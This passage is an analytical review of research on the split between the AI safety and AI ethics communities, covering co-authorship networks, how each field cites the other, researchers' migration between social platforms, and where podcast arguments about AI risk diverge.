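Roytburg and Miller report homophily of 83.1 per cent overall, 73.5 per cent for safety and 68.2 per cent for ethics. The overall figure is higher than both of the others because a cross tie counts once in the overall figure but also counts against each group separately. In a network with five safety ties, three ethics ties and two cross ties, overall homophily is 8/10, or 80 per cent, safety homophily is 5/7, or 71 per cent, and ethics homophily is 3/5, or 60 per cent.

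Roytburg and Miller's homophily figures show that their count included only two groups, so they must have either left out ties to mixed authors or assigned those authors to one side. By the same formulas, a safety figure of 73.5 per cent means about 277 safety ties for every 100 cross ties, and an ethics figure of 68.2 per cent means about 214 ethics ties. That makes 491 matching ties out of 591, or 83.1 per cent, which is the overall figure they report. The other homophily figures in the paper are also consistent with two groups, to within rounding.

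This matters for judging how high 83.1 per cent is. If people formed ties at random, the expected share of matching ties would be the sum of the squared group shares. Without the mixed authors, 55 per cent of people are in safety and 45 per cent in ethics, so the right comparison is about 51 per cent. With all three groups included, the expected share would be about 38 per cent (0.27² + 0.22² + 0.51²). Cross ties make up 17 per cent of the total, about a third of the 49 per cent expected by chance.

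| Homophily | Authors: observed | Authors: random ties | Papers: observed | Papers: random ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 83.1% | 51% | 71.2% | 50% |
| Safety | 73.5% | 38% | 46.5% | 33% |
| Ethics | 68.2% | 29% | 61.6% | 34% |

Some of the homophily among authors comes from how they are labeled, because the keywords in a joint paper count toward the label of each of its authors. Suppose a fairness researcher and a robustness researcher write a paper about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. The paper gives the fairness researcher her first safety keyword, which makes her a mixed author. If the count leaves out mixed authors, it also leaves out this collaboration between the two fields.

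Taken literally, the labelling rule allows no ties between the two sides, so homophily would have to be 100 per cent. If someone who had only ever matched safety keywords wrote a paper with someone who had only ever matched ethics keywords, the paper would have to match at least one keyword, and one of them would no longer fit their label. Roytburg and Miller did find cross ties, so they must have used a looser rule for this calculation, perhaps one that put each mixed author on the side whose keywords they used more. With two sides of similar size, random ties would still match about half the time. Roytburg and Miller have since released their code, so someone could check which rule they used.

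They compared their result with 1,000 networks in which they randomly shuffled the labels, and with others in which they rewired the ties. Their result was far higher than either. But shuffling also breaks the connection between a joint paper and its authors' labels, so it can't correct for this problem. A fairer test would label each author using only the papers they wrote without the co-author in question.

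The second network, which links papers that share an author, is more trustworthy, because sharing an author doesn't change the words in either paper. Its homophily is 71.2 per cent, against about 50 per cent for random links. Leaving mixed papers aside, 53.5 per cent of safety papers' links go to ethics papers. Roytburg and Miller explain the lower homophily by a small number of authors who write in both fields and so connect whole clusters of papers. When they removed the 400 best-connected papers, the share of safety papers' links that go to other safety papers rose from 46.5 to 62.0 per cent, which supports this explanation, though the equivalent share for ethics papers fell from 61.6 to 56.7 per cent.

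### Distances and bridges

Roytburg and Miller also measured how many hops separate two researchers. Co-authors are one hop apart, and people who share a co-author are two hops apart. The table gives the percentage of pairs within a given number of hops of each other.

| Hops | Safety to safety | Ethics to ethics | Safety to ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
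| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

The paper emphasises its five-hop result, in which the real network connects only 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 per cent when labels are shuffled. This is weak evidence of a divide. Pairs within the same field average 19.3 per cent, which is also below 21.5, probably because shuffling gives single-field labels to some well-connected mixed authors. At five hops, two ethics researchers are also less likely to be connected than an ethics researcher and a safety researcher, more likely because ethics researchers work in smaller and more scattered teams than because they avoid one another. By seven hops, the difference between same-field and cross-field pairs is no longer statistically significant.

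The connections between the fields depend on a few people. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between the fields, and the top 5 per cent lie on 88.1 per cent. Roytburg and Miller call this structure extremely fragile. But the figures are still 52.9 and 86.4 per cent when the labels are shuffled, so a few prolific people connect nearly any two groups in this network, however one divides it. Paths through the top 1 per cent also "vanish entirely" after the removal of 100 authors, but the same thing happens in both comparison networks, because the removed authors include that top 1 per cent.

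### Four ways to treat the other field

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines what researchers write about one another, which co-authorship data can't show. It covers 3,555 papers released up to July 2025. The 1,775 ethics papers are the complete output of the two main AI ethics conferences since 2018. The 1,780 safety papers come from an earlier collection of peer-reviewed work and from the publications of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. The study includes preprints, which Roytburg and Miller had excluded, because safety has no comparable conference and much of its research appears first in that form.

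A language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, read the full papers and gave each two scores from 1 to 4. The first, engagement, is how directly a paper deals with the other field's positions or with the tensions between the fields. A passing citation scores 2, and a paper with the other field as its central topic scores 4. The second, integration, is how far the paper brings the two fields' concerns together. A paper that treats the other field only as an opponent scores 1, and one that builds a joint method or proposal scores 4. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high, which gives four modes:

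| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers | Number of papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 1.4% | 2.7% | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.2% | 2.1% | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.5% | 0.3% | 32 |

Excluding 19 papers whose full text was not online, 95.4 per cent of the ethics and safety papers do not engage with the other field. Three quarters of ethics papers and 60 per cent of safety papers never refer to it. Most of the rest mention it without discussing its views.

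Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a "deliberate refusal" to deal with the substance of the dispute, but the model scored only whether a paper dealt with it. An engineer who publishes a method for filtering noise from a robot's sensors counts as disengaged, and so does a sociologist who studies how warehouse software sets shifts, even if neither has heard of the dispute. The 95.4 per cent therefore measures silence on the dispute, which has many causes besides refusal.

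Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's term "confrontation" also covers ordinary scientific objections. They warn that confrontation can descend into personal attacks, but one of their examples is a paper arguing that worries about loss of control assume abilities that deployed systems often lack, a claim that evidence could prove right or wrong.

The two fields differ in the small remainder. Ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field, while safety papers are about twice as likely to coexist with the other field or bridge the two. Of the ethics papers that mention safety research, 5.5 per cent confront it, compared with 0.9 per cent of the safety papers that mention ethics research. This fits the public record, in which Bender and Gebru reject safety research more openly than most safety researchers reject their work.

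Academic custom may explain part of the difference. Lamers, Boyack and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature*, searched more than four million articles for phrases such as "contrary to previous studies". They found disagreement in 0.31 per cent of the sentences that cite other work. The rate was 0.06 per cent in mathematics and computer science and ten times as high, 0.61 per cent, in the social sciences and humanities. AI ethics draws more of its members from the social sciences and humanities, where people are used to criticising one another in print. These rates count sentences, so they can't be compared directly with a count of papers. Still, open disagreement is rare even in the social sciences and humanities, and 32 confrontational papers in 3,536 is not a surprising number.

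These small numbers are also uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model by scoring 272 papers themselves: all 172 that it had first placed in a rare mode and 100 of the disengaged ones. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was a mediocre 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where they disagreed with the model, they read its explanations and changed their own scores if persuaded. That raised the values to 0.68 and 0.62, but their revised scores were no longer independent of the model's. A sample of 100 disengaged papers is also small for finding rare cases. Even if the model had classified all 100 correctly, up to 3 per cent of all disengaged papers could belong elsewhere. That would be about 100 papers, when the three rare modes together have only 163. Most papers would still be disengaged after such an error, but the order of the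 rare modes might change.

### What the two literatures share

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also sorted the papers by the risks they discuss and the remedies they propose. Only ethics papers deal much with racial disparity, face recognition, or the lack of any way to appeal against an automated decision, while only safety papers deal much with hidden backdoors in models, self-improving agents, or monitoring a model's written reasoning.

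Other problems appear in both literatures in different forms. Researchers in both fields ask why a system produced a given output. Ethics researchers usually ask on behalf of somebody affected by the decision, such as a rejected loan applicant who needs to know what to change, while safety researchers look inside the model for mechanisms they can monitor and control. Both groups study what happens when conditions change after training, but an ethics researcher might find that a hiring program has become unfair to older applicants, while a safety researcher might find that a robot has started to fail. Both also complain about badly designed benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, and worry about deliberate misuse, poor documentation of training data and weak governance.

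Safety and ethics research overlap most often on human values. Safety researchers have methods for training a model to follow people's preferences, and ethics researchers ask whose preferences those should be. Work on moral reasoning appears in 31 per cent of the bridging papers and the same share of the confrontational ones, but in only 10 per cent of the disengaged ones. Some researchers use a safety technique to represent several moral views at once, while others argue that no single training target could adequately represent those views.

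About a fifth of the disengaged papers address robustness to errors and attacks, while none of the 59 bridging papers or 32 confrontational papers do. This is good evidence that much of the disengagement is due to subject matter. Researchers writing a technical paper on robustness have little reason to discuss the other field, whatever they think of it.

Solutions to shared problems can conflict. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research showing that methods for reducing toxic speech can make a language model less fair to marginalised groups, and a proof that it is harder to make learning both robust and private than to give it either property alone. They suggest systematically studying how one field's safeguards interfere with the other's. The papers that do engage rarely reject a risk or remedy outright. A second model classified 71 per cent of 1,254 passages of analysis as support, 26 per cent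 as qualified support and 1.4 per cent as opposition.

The two literatures also appear to be growing more alike. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared titles and abstracts by year and found that the average similarity between the fields increased, mainly because safety papers came to resemble ethics papers. They caution that researchers now write with the help of language models, which may be making their prose more alike.

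### Separation and hostility

Roytburg and Miller infer from the overlap in subjects that the barriers between the fields are "more social and institutional than they are intellectual". They suggest that the barriers come from two quarrels. One is the distraction argument. The other, which they call the scoping argument, is engineers' complaint that ethics researchers ask for things like "justice" without saying what anyone should build differently. Both quarrels are real, but Roytburg and Miller don't test whether either affects who works with whom.

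Social scientists have disagreed before about how to interpret gaps in a network. In *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010), Shwed and Bearman used divisions in citation networks to measure how contested a scientific question was. As researchers came to agree that smoking causes cancer and that coffee doesn't, these divisions accounted for less of the network's structure. Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark objected in *Detecting Communities through Network Data* (2012) that this method assumes that papers which don't cite each other disagree. Shwed and Bearman defended the method in *Symmetry Is Beautiful*. One of its advantages is that it needs no expert to judge the papers' contents. But the method starts with the literature on a single question, where researchers who ignore one another may well disagree. The safety and ethics collections cover hundreds of questions,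 so the objection applies to them much more strongly.

Specialisation alone would produce separate networks. A mathematician who proves theorems about noisy data has no particular reason to write a paper with someone who interviews tenants turned down by screening software. People also find co-authors at the conferences they attend. The two ethics conferences supplied 1,349 of the papers Roytburg and Miller studied, and an ethics researcher who goes to both every year will mostly meet other ethics researchers.

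Researchers also cluster by type of employer, even within a field. *What holds AI safety together?*, an analysis by social science doctoral students of 200 AI safety papers and their 1,815 authors, found that academics and company researchers formed distinct clusters. More than 95 per cent of the authors still belonged to one connected network, often linked by people who had worked at more than one kind of institution. Fewer than 10 per cent of the authors had several affiliations, but they made up over 60 per cent of the most important connectors. Readers objected that 200 hand-picked papers were too few, and the students agreed to try a larger set. If the pattern holds, groups that share a cause and often read the same work can still be visibly divided, with a few people connecting them.

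The keywords can also separate people who do similar work. Roytburg and Miller put "explainability" on the safety list and "transparency" on the ethics list, although many researchers use the two words for much the same thing. Someone who explains automated loan decisions could be counted in either field depending on which word they use. If the two communities use different words for the same problem, the keywords will make them look as if they work on different problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh avoid this by sorting papers by where they were published, but they too start from two camps, a division that Bristow and colleagues had called a false binary.

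In both studies, "safety" covers far more researchers than the community that fears human extinction. Roytburg and Miller's keywords include "out-of-distribution" and "validation", and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's safety papers include work on mislabelled data and on how robots explore. A researcher in either collection may think existential risk is nonsense. The studies measure a separation between research subjects, which overlaps only partly with the separation between people who disagree about extinction.

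Hostility could still be one of the causes, and researchers could test for it with data they already have. They could calculate homophily separately for the years before and after the pause letter of March 2023. If the public quarrel discouraged collaboration, co-authorship across the two fields should have fallen after the letter, or at least grown more slowly than the number of researchers would predict. Researchers could also compare safety and ethics with two fields that have no quarrel, such as computer vision and machine translation. If those are just as separate, hostility adds little to the division. Finally, they could look only at people who study the same problem, such as explaining a model's decisions, and check whether those people still avoid co-authors from the other side.

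### The barriers researchers report

In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them to find out why so few people in these fields do research with human participants (such as interviews, surveys and experiments), even though both fields aim to protect people. This kind of research has a stronger tradition in AI ethics, so the obstacles to it are also obstacles to working across the divide.

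Respondents rated how much each obstacle had affected them, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (highly). Lack of time had the highest average, at 2.6, followed by lack of funding at 2.3, lack of participants at 1.8 and lack of collaborators at 1.7. Worry about harm to their careers averaged only 0.9. One interviewee estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than a thousand dollars. Another had to abandon a planned $300,000 experiment on how people work with AI after losing a grant.

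Researchers' views and practices also differ by training. Technical researchers rated their uncertainty about methods at 1.9, compared with 0.9 for sociotechnical researchers, who study AI together with the people and institutions around it. Technical researchers also considered research with human participants less useful and collaborated less across disciplines. An interviewee with a technical background suspected that qualitative evidence was "easier to manipulate" than numbers. A sociotechnical researcher complained about colleagues' obsession with scale and insisted that "you can still learn a lot from 10 people".

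Bo and colleagues conclude that the barrier is "not disagreement about what matters, but access to knowledge and people". Their survey gives this some support. Respondents from different disciplines largely agreed on how serious each of four risks was, including human extinction and biased decisions. Of the 93 respondents, 77 said they worked in more than one research area, which is hard to reconcile with two closed camps.

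The interviews still contain some boundary-work, often between supervisors and their students. One doctoral student's adviser only wanted to beat benchmarks and build AGI, so the student planned to "shoehorn in" questions about people while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. A woman in a theoretical group avoided studies with human participants because she feared colleagues would dismiss her as doing "'woman' research". A co-authorship network can't show this kind of self-exclusion, because a joint project that a student gives up to keep a supervisor's respect produces no paper.

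Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose purpose is to bring the two fields together. People who despise the other side are unlikely to attend, and Bo and colleagues acknowledge that their interviewees were probably already sympathetic to research with human participants. The survey also sorted people by discipline rather than by camp, and its list of obstacles didn't include dislike or distrust of the other field. Respondents could report a lack of collaborators, but not whether they had never looked for any, had looked and found none, or had been turned down by someone from the other field.

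## Movement between online platforms

Replying to a stranger on Twitter takes far less time than finding a co-author, and people in all four communities used to do it. When "Beff Jezos" announced effective accelerationism on Twitter in May 2022, Timnit Gebru called its followers "absolutely bonkers", as The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* records. The exchange was unfriendly, but each side could see what the other was writing. Elon Musk bought Twitter (later renamed X) that October, and within days some of Gebru's colleagues were posting from a server run by her institute, DAIR.

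### Where the safety community has talked

The AI safety community has mostly moved to platforms it built for itself. In the late 1990s Eliezer Yudkowsky told the Extropians' mailing list that most people can't think coherently about technology too many "shock levels" beyond what they know. He started a separate list, SL4, for ideas at the fourth and most shocking level. A participant's memoir, *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, describes AGI as its main subject. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first email to 6 February 2000. The list, then, attracted people who didn't find superintelligence absurd from the start.

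In November 2006 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson became the main writers of Overcoming Bias, a group blog about human rationality. Yudkowsky started LessWrong in February 2009 with his posts from Overcoming Bias, which then became Hanson's personal blog. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky wanted a lasting culture that would keep finding and training safety researchers so that he could concentrate on research. LessWrong grew quickly but declined so badly in 2015 and 2016 that some users declared it dead. A team led by Oliver Habryka took over in 2017, as *A Brief History of LessWrong* recounts.

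The community also opened more specialised sites. The EA Forum, which started in 2014, covers charity and animal welfare as well as AI. The Alignment Forum opened in 2018 for technical research. Anyone can read it, but only approved members can post there directly, and their posts also appear on LessWrong. Scott Alexander took down his blog in 2020 because a New York Times reporter planned to publish his surname, and he reopened it the next year on Substack, a newsletter service. Zvi Mowshowitz publishes there too. Substack and X reach people who don't use LessWrong, which is one reason Jacob Coxon's resignation post could spread so far.

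### Departures from Twitter, and those who stayed

AI ethics researchers had depended on Twitter, a platform they did not own. *Straddling Two Platforms* (2025) attributes the general movement away from Twitter to a long decline in users' relationship with the site, and to Musk's statements about moderation, his layoffs and the introduction of paid verification. Ethics researchers may have had another reason to leave, since the layoffs included Twitter's AI ethics team.

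Many people went to Mastodon, a network of independently run servers that exchange posts. Each server sets its own rules and can cut off others. Bender joined DAIR's server on 4 November 2022, eight days after Musk took over Twitter, and was still posting there in March 2026. Gebru also has an account there, listed by Fedi.Directory. In a pinned post, Bender says she uses Mastodon for public scholarship, as she used Twitter, but finds it "'splainy" and exhausting. On the morning she wrote the post, a man had explained "garbage in, garbage out", a principle computing students learn in their first week, to Bender, who directs a degree programme in computational linguistics.

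Bluesky, which looks much more like the old Twitter than Mastodon does, opened to the public in February 2024. It grew from 3 million to 25.9 million users by that December, according to *Who Belongs Together?* (2026). Gebru has an account there, and Bender was posting there in November 2025. DAIR's Bluesky profile directs readers to its Mastodon and LinkedIn accounts. They all used Bluesky in addition to Mastodon.

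Accelerationists mostly stayed on Twitter, where their movement began. Jezos called e/acc a "direct product" of the site's technology subculture. It spread through users' profiles and through Twitter Spaces, live audio conversations where the founders talked to anyone curious. During one in March 2023, the musician Grimes warned them that they were "freaking people out" and that nonprofits would respond by agitating for regulation. Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* notes that the movement's longer manifestos circulated on Substack. Musk's takeover gave accelerationists little reason to leave Twitter, because they disliked heavy moderation.

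*The slow death of the accelerationist* (2026), a post on LessWrong, argues that e/acc has almost disappeared from X because believing in AI's importance no longer makes anyone special. A commenter suggested instead that e/acc faded because it wanted an unregulated technology industry and largely got one. Neither writer counted posts on X, and the accounts that attacked safety advocates there in September 2026 did so without using the e/acc name.

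Skeptics have never gathered on one platform. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write a newsletter on Substack, and others post wherever their colleagues do.

### What researchers have measured

No published study seems to have tracked the four communities across platforms. The best evidence is about academics in general, who are easier to trace because they use their real names.

Wang, Koneru and Rajtmajer (2024), in *The Failed Migration of Academic Twitter*, followed 7,542 academics who had added their names to public lists of scholars on Mastodon by early November 2022. That month 7,505 of them posted on Mastodon, but by October 2023 only 2,398 did, a fall of 68 per cent. Of the 3,131 academics the team could match to Twitter accounts, about 80 per cent were still active on Twitter after the year ended. Only 7 per cent had stayed on Mastodon long-term and abandoned or locked their Twitter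 accounts.

After allowing for other differences, people on Mastodon servers devoted to a field or topic were about 16 per cent less likely to go quiet at any given time than people on general servers. Among information security researchers, most of whom had gathered on one server, 41 per cent were in the most persistent quarter of the whole sample. People with many Twitter followers were more likely to give up on Mastodon, presumably because they had more to lose by leaving Twitter. DAIR's server is also devoted to a topic, which might help explain why Bender stayed, but Wang and colleagues didn't study AI ethics researchers separately.

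More academics tried Bluesky. Quelle, Denker and colleagues (2025), in *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration*, compared 276,431 academics on Twitter with 16.7 million Bluesky accounts. By December 2024, 18 per cent of the academics had joined Bluesky, or 27 per cent of those who had used Twitter that year. The rate was 31.3 per cent in the arts and humanities and 26.8 per cent in the social sciences, but 15.7 per cent in engineering and computer science.

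Quelle and colleagues used a Brazilian court's suspension of X on 30 August 2024 to test whether contacts influenced one another or were just similar people reacting to the same news. About 7 per cent of the Brazilian academics joined Bluesky within 30 days, compared with 0.37 per cent of the whole sample. The ban didn't stop anyone abroad from using X, but foreign academics who followed at least four Brazilians became over 7 per cent more likely to join Bluesky than those who followed none. Most of the difference arose in the first week. Some of them may have been reacting to Brazilian news rather than to their contacts, but the two groups had been joining at similar rates before the ban.

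In a second test, covering the whole period, the team used 225 characteristics to match each academic whose contact had just joined Bluesky with similar academics whose contacts hadn't. A contact's move roughly doubled an academic's chance of joining the next day, and the effect faded within a week. On this estimate, influence accounts for 56 per cent of the moves by academics with a contact who had just joined. The other 44 per cent would probably have happened anyway.

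A single contact was usually enough to prompt an academic on X to join Bluesky. Quelle and colleagues trained a classifier on simulated migrations to work out why each person had moved. It attributed 64 per cent of moves to contacts who each independently raised the chance of moving, 32 per cent to outside shocks such as the American election of November 2024, and less than 4 per cent to people waiting for several contacts to go first. Academics could experiment with Bluesky because they didn't have to leave X. By early 2025, 18.6 per cent of those who joined Bluesky had deleted their X accounts, or about 3 per cent of all the academics in the study.

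These findings suggest but don't establish that AI ethics researchers were more likely than safety researchers to join Bluesky. AI ethics draws more on the social sciences and humanities, so if both groups behaved like others in their disciplines, ethics researchers would have joined at up to twice the rate of safety researchers. Academics who posted about AI were also especially likely to join, but the data show only whether they discussed AI, so the joiners could have been critics, enthusiasts or both. The findings also cover only academics, which leaves out many safety advocates and most accelerationists.

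Evidence about the AI communities themselves comes from individual accounts and anecdotes. In *Will there be a replacement for machine learning Twitter*, a forum thread from after Musk's takeover, one participant predicted that "ML Twitter will stay ML Twitter", while another pointed out that DAIR had already moved to Mastodon. Some of the people they had in mind stayed on Twitter, and others left.

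### How moving sorts an audience

People with different opinions usually leave a platform at different rates. People who disliked Musk's politics had more reason to leave X than people who admired them. The first people to leave draw their contacts after them, and those contacts mostly share their views because people tend to follow others like themselves. *Flocking to Mastodon* (2023), a study of 136,009 people who moved from Twitter, found that 4 per cent later switched Mastodon servers to join the people they had followed on Twitter. Bluesky made this easier with "starter packs", lists of recommended accounts that a newcomer can follow at once.

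Opponents then meet less often. Suppose 100 ethics researchers and 100 accelerationists argue on one platform, 40 of the ethics researchers and 5 of the accelerationists open accounts on another, and four in five of those who do so stay active on both. The table shows the percentage of each platform's active users who are ethics researchers. The numbers are invented, except that the four-in-five share is close to what Quelle and colleagues found.

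| | Old platform | New platform |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone moves | 50% | – |
| Movers leave the old platform completely | 39% | 89% |
| Four in five movers stay active on both | 48% | 89% |

The new platform is one-sided whether people leave the old one or keep using both. The old platform changes much less if they keep using it, although someone who logs in once a month to announce a paper provides less opposition than someone who argues every day.

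Norms can then tighten on the new platform without anyone planning it. With few opponents left to object, members can treat their own side's assumptions as ordinary good manners. A newcomer who breaks these unwritten rules gets a hostile reception and leaves, so the next newcomer finds an even more uniform group.

### Voting on LessWrong and replying on X

LessWrong's rules can sort users wherever they came from. Readers' votes give each user a score called karma, which affects how much they can write. Users with less than 5 karma may write three comments a day and two posts a week, while those who fall below zero may write one comment a day and one post every two weeks. The site's team had considered such limits before, but they seemed more urgent in April 2023, when an article by Yudkowsky in *Time* and other news about AI brought many newcomers. *Pro tips for commenting on LessWrong*,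 the team's guide to the limits, says that new users who want to discuss AI face "particularly high standards".

The guide also answers users who think that they lose votes merely for disagreeing. It describes how comments usually fare:

| | Weak comment | Strong comment |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the site's consensus | Gains some votes | Gains votes |
| Disagrees with the consensus | Loses some votes, or many if rude | Gains many votes |

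The LessWrong team emphasises how the site treats excellent dissent, and for a long time its most popular post was Holden Karnofsky's critique of Yudkowsky's institute. But the treatment of mediocre comments matters more for sorting, since most comments on any website are mediocre. A newcomer who writes ten mediocre comments in favour of the consensus will gain permission to write more, while one who writes ten against it may soon be limited to one a day. The site could therefore lose most of its ordinary dissenters even though its members sincerely admire the best ones.

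LessWrong has tried to reduce this effect. Readers can vote separately on whether they agree with a comment, and that vote doesn't affect karma or rate limits. But one user complained that people who see a low agreement score then downvote the comment's karma as well. Another objected, in *Rate limiting as a mod tool*, that users could silence people they disliked by downvoting their comments. The stronger limits apply only after several different people have downvoted someone, but the team concedes that anyone who writes a lot will collect several downvotes even if most readers like their comments.

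LessWrong moderators also restrict some users by hand. For *What's with all the bans recently*, one restricted user examined the others on the list and found that many were worried about AI, though the user had expected to find that moderators were punishing people who doubted its danger. Habryka, a moderator, replied that LessWrong is a "walled garden" where nobody has a right to be. He said he tries hard not to build an "ideological echo chamber" and is slower to restrict people who disagree with him, though he does judge people by how they reason.

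The list supports Habryka, although it is short and the reviewer had a grievance. Judging people by how they reason can still exclude a whole discipline. A sociologist who argues from interviews and never states a probability may look like a poor thinker to people who learned to reason from Yudkowsky's essays. One commenter on the complaint recalled getting a similar reception in 2009, along with advice from other users to read those essays with some reverence. The commenter did, and came to share many of the site's values and tastes. Another commenter, who thought LessWrong suffered from groupthink, had stopped taking part because of the limits, so a later survey of the site's users would include only the first.

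On X, almost anyone can reply to a public post unless its author restricts replies, and people can't lose posting privileges just because their opinions are unpopular. X ranks posts partly by how likely people are to react to them, gives paying subscribers' replies more prominence, and pays some popular accounts. An insult can therefore reach more people by drawing angry replies. Opponents meet more often on X than on LessWrong, but they have less reason to try to persuade each other.

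### A million Bluesky posts

On 26 November 2024, Daniel van Strien, a machine learning librarian at Hugging Face, uploaded a dataset of one million public Bluesky posts for "machine learning research and experimentation with social media data", which started the clearest clash over norms on one of the new platforms. Silicon Republic's *Bluesky dataset for AI training removed from Hugging Face* (2024) reports that he took the dataset down and apologised the next day.

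404 Media, which had publicised the dataset, counted hundreds of replies from people outraged that someone had collected their posts without permission. Yan reports in *A Spark of the Anti-AI Backlash (on Bluesky)* that others swore at van Strien or accused him of theft. Van Strien said he had wanted to support the development of tools for Bluesky, but accepted that he had violated "principles of transparency and consent". Bluesky said it was looking into ways for users to give or refuse consent.

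Van Strien had followed the usual practice among machine learning developers, who share public data so that others can check and build on their work. Bluesky deliberately lets anyone download its public posts, and he had described what the dataset was for. Many users thought letting people read a post was different from letting them add it to a dataset for training AI. AI ethics researchers had long made a similar argument. Gebru and others had proposed that every dataset come with a record of how its makers collected it and whether the people in it had agreed.

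Both sides had a reasonable case, but the users had the stronger one on consent. Few people who join a social network read its developer documentation, and van Strien's dataset included information that could identify them. But Bluesky's openness also allowed Quelle and colleagues to match academics by name with their accounts, and that study caused no comparable uproar. The purpose of the copying evidently mattered to people as much as the copying itself. Many had moved to Bluesky partly to get away from technology companies, and when an AI company's employee posted there, it looked as if one of those companies had followed them.

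The protest succeeded against van Strien, the person most willing to listen, but 404 Media reported that by 3 December other people had published several larger datasets, including one of almost 300 million posts that still identified who wrote them. Yan wrote that the episode had left AI developers feeling unwelcome on Bluesky. If many of them left, this would be an example of norms tightening, because the people most likely to defend van Strien would be absent from the next argument. Nobody has counted how many left, and many of the angry users had no connection to AI ethics research.

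### Do the communities live in echo chambers?

In an echo chamber, people mostly hear opinions they already hold. If moving between platforms had put the AI communities in echo chambers, their opponents' arguments should have stopped reaching them.

The evidence on cross-posting gives this idea some support. *Flocking to Mastodon* found that on average only 1.53 per cent of a person's Mastodon posts were identical to their tweets, which suggests that the platform readers use affects which messages they see. However, that figure leaves out reworded posts, and much of the early talk on Mastodon was about Mastodon itself. The AI safety community cross-posts far more systematically, but between its own sites. An argument that appears on both the Alignment Forum and LessWrong reaches two overlapping audiences, neither of which includes many accelerationists.

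People who use several platforms are evidence against echo chambers. About 40 per cent of the academics whom Wang and colleagues matched were fairly active on both Mastodon and Twitter, and most of those who joined Bluesky kept using X. Accelerationists also still talk to their critics. In early 2026 Guillaume Verdon, speaking for e/acc, debated Vitalik Buterin, who spoke for d/acc.

Screenshots and links carry opponents' arguments to people who have left a platform. In January 2026 Bender objected to opponents who called resistance to AI "denialism". In March she noticed people saying that someone had used ChatGPT to cure a dog's cancer, looked into the story, and gave her Mastodon followers an answer to use the next time they heard it. She and her readers plainly know what opponents are saying, but her readers see the claims together with a rebuttal, and the people who made the claims may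 never see it or get a chance to respond. Screenshots also tend to show opponents at their silliest. Researchers who record only who follows and replies to whom will miss arguments that spread this way.

Separation may affect how civilly people treat the other side more than what they know about it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examined 931,640 posts on Reddit, a site divided into thousands of topic-based communities. In communities devoted to supporting, opposing or debating AI, 30.0 per cent of posts were toxic, compared with 4.4 per cent in general AI communities. But some of the more toxic communities exist so that the two sides can argue, so contact with opponents may cause as much of the toxicity as isolation does. Angry people also seek out such communities. Most of the dispute there is about generative AI, and only a small part is about extinction.

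More contact between the communities wouldn't necessarily bring them closer together. In an experiment published in 2018, Christopher Bail and colleagues paid American Twitter users to follow, for a month, an account that retweeted messages from the other political side. Republicans became more conservative, and Democrats didn't become noticeably more moderate.

Researchers could test the explanation directly by choosing people whose position was clear before October 2022, such as Bender's co-authors, regular writers on the Alignment Forum and the first accounts to display "e/acc". They could count how often these people replied to one another, including by screenshot, on every platform they used before and after Musk's takeover. Bluesky's data would be free, but X ended free access for researchers in 2023.

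## What each community accepts as evidence

Most people in the AI dispute know roughly what their opponents think, even if only secondhand, but few change their minds. They may disagree about facts, values, or what would count as evidence. More research can settle a disagreement about facts, but it won't help when each side rejects the other's kind of research.

### Where the arguments part

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the exact points at which arguments about AI diverge. They used episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, from the first in April 2018 to episode 493 in March 2026. Fridman interviews AI researchers, executives and other public figures for two or three hours at a time.

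Language models did most of the analysis. They summarised what each guest had said about AI's risks, then broke each summary into conclusions and the premises that supported them. They sorted the premises into five types: facts about the present or past, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, value judgements, and definitions. People often leave premises unstated, so the models also added any that an argument needed to make sense. DeepSeek and Claude did each step separately, and GPT-4.1 compared their answers and made the final decision.

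The researchers found 1,943 conclusions, of which 209 were about existential risk, 87 of them optimistic and 106 pessimistic. They paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one and dropped the pairs in which both came from the same person, which left 9,182. Using models, they classified 82 per cent of these pairs as direct conflicts, meaning that nobody could consistently hold both conclusions. They then looked for the premises that clashed in each conflicting pair, and counted a clash as a root disagreement if it didn't depend on any other.

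Guests will often disagree over the types of premise they use often, so the table compares each type's share of root disagreements with its share of all premises in the same arguments.

| Type | Share of root disagreements | Share of premises | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% | +11.5 (6.4 to 16.9) |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% | +15.0 (11.1 to 19.0) |
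| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% | −19.6 (−23.5 to −15.6) |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 16.6% | −5.4 (−7.9 to −2.7) |

The few remaining disagreements were about definitions. So Fridman's guests mostly disagreed about what AI will become and what would happen as a result, and seldom about what AI can do today or whether extinction would be bad. The same method gave different results for AI companionship. Three quarters of the opposed pairs there were compatible and values seemed to matter more, although the sample was too small to be sure.

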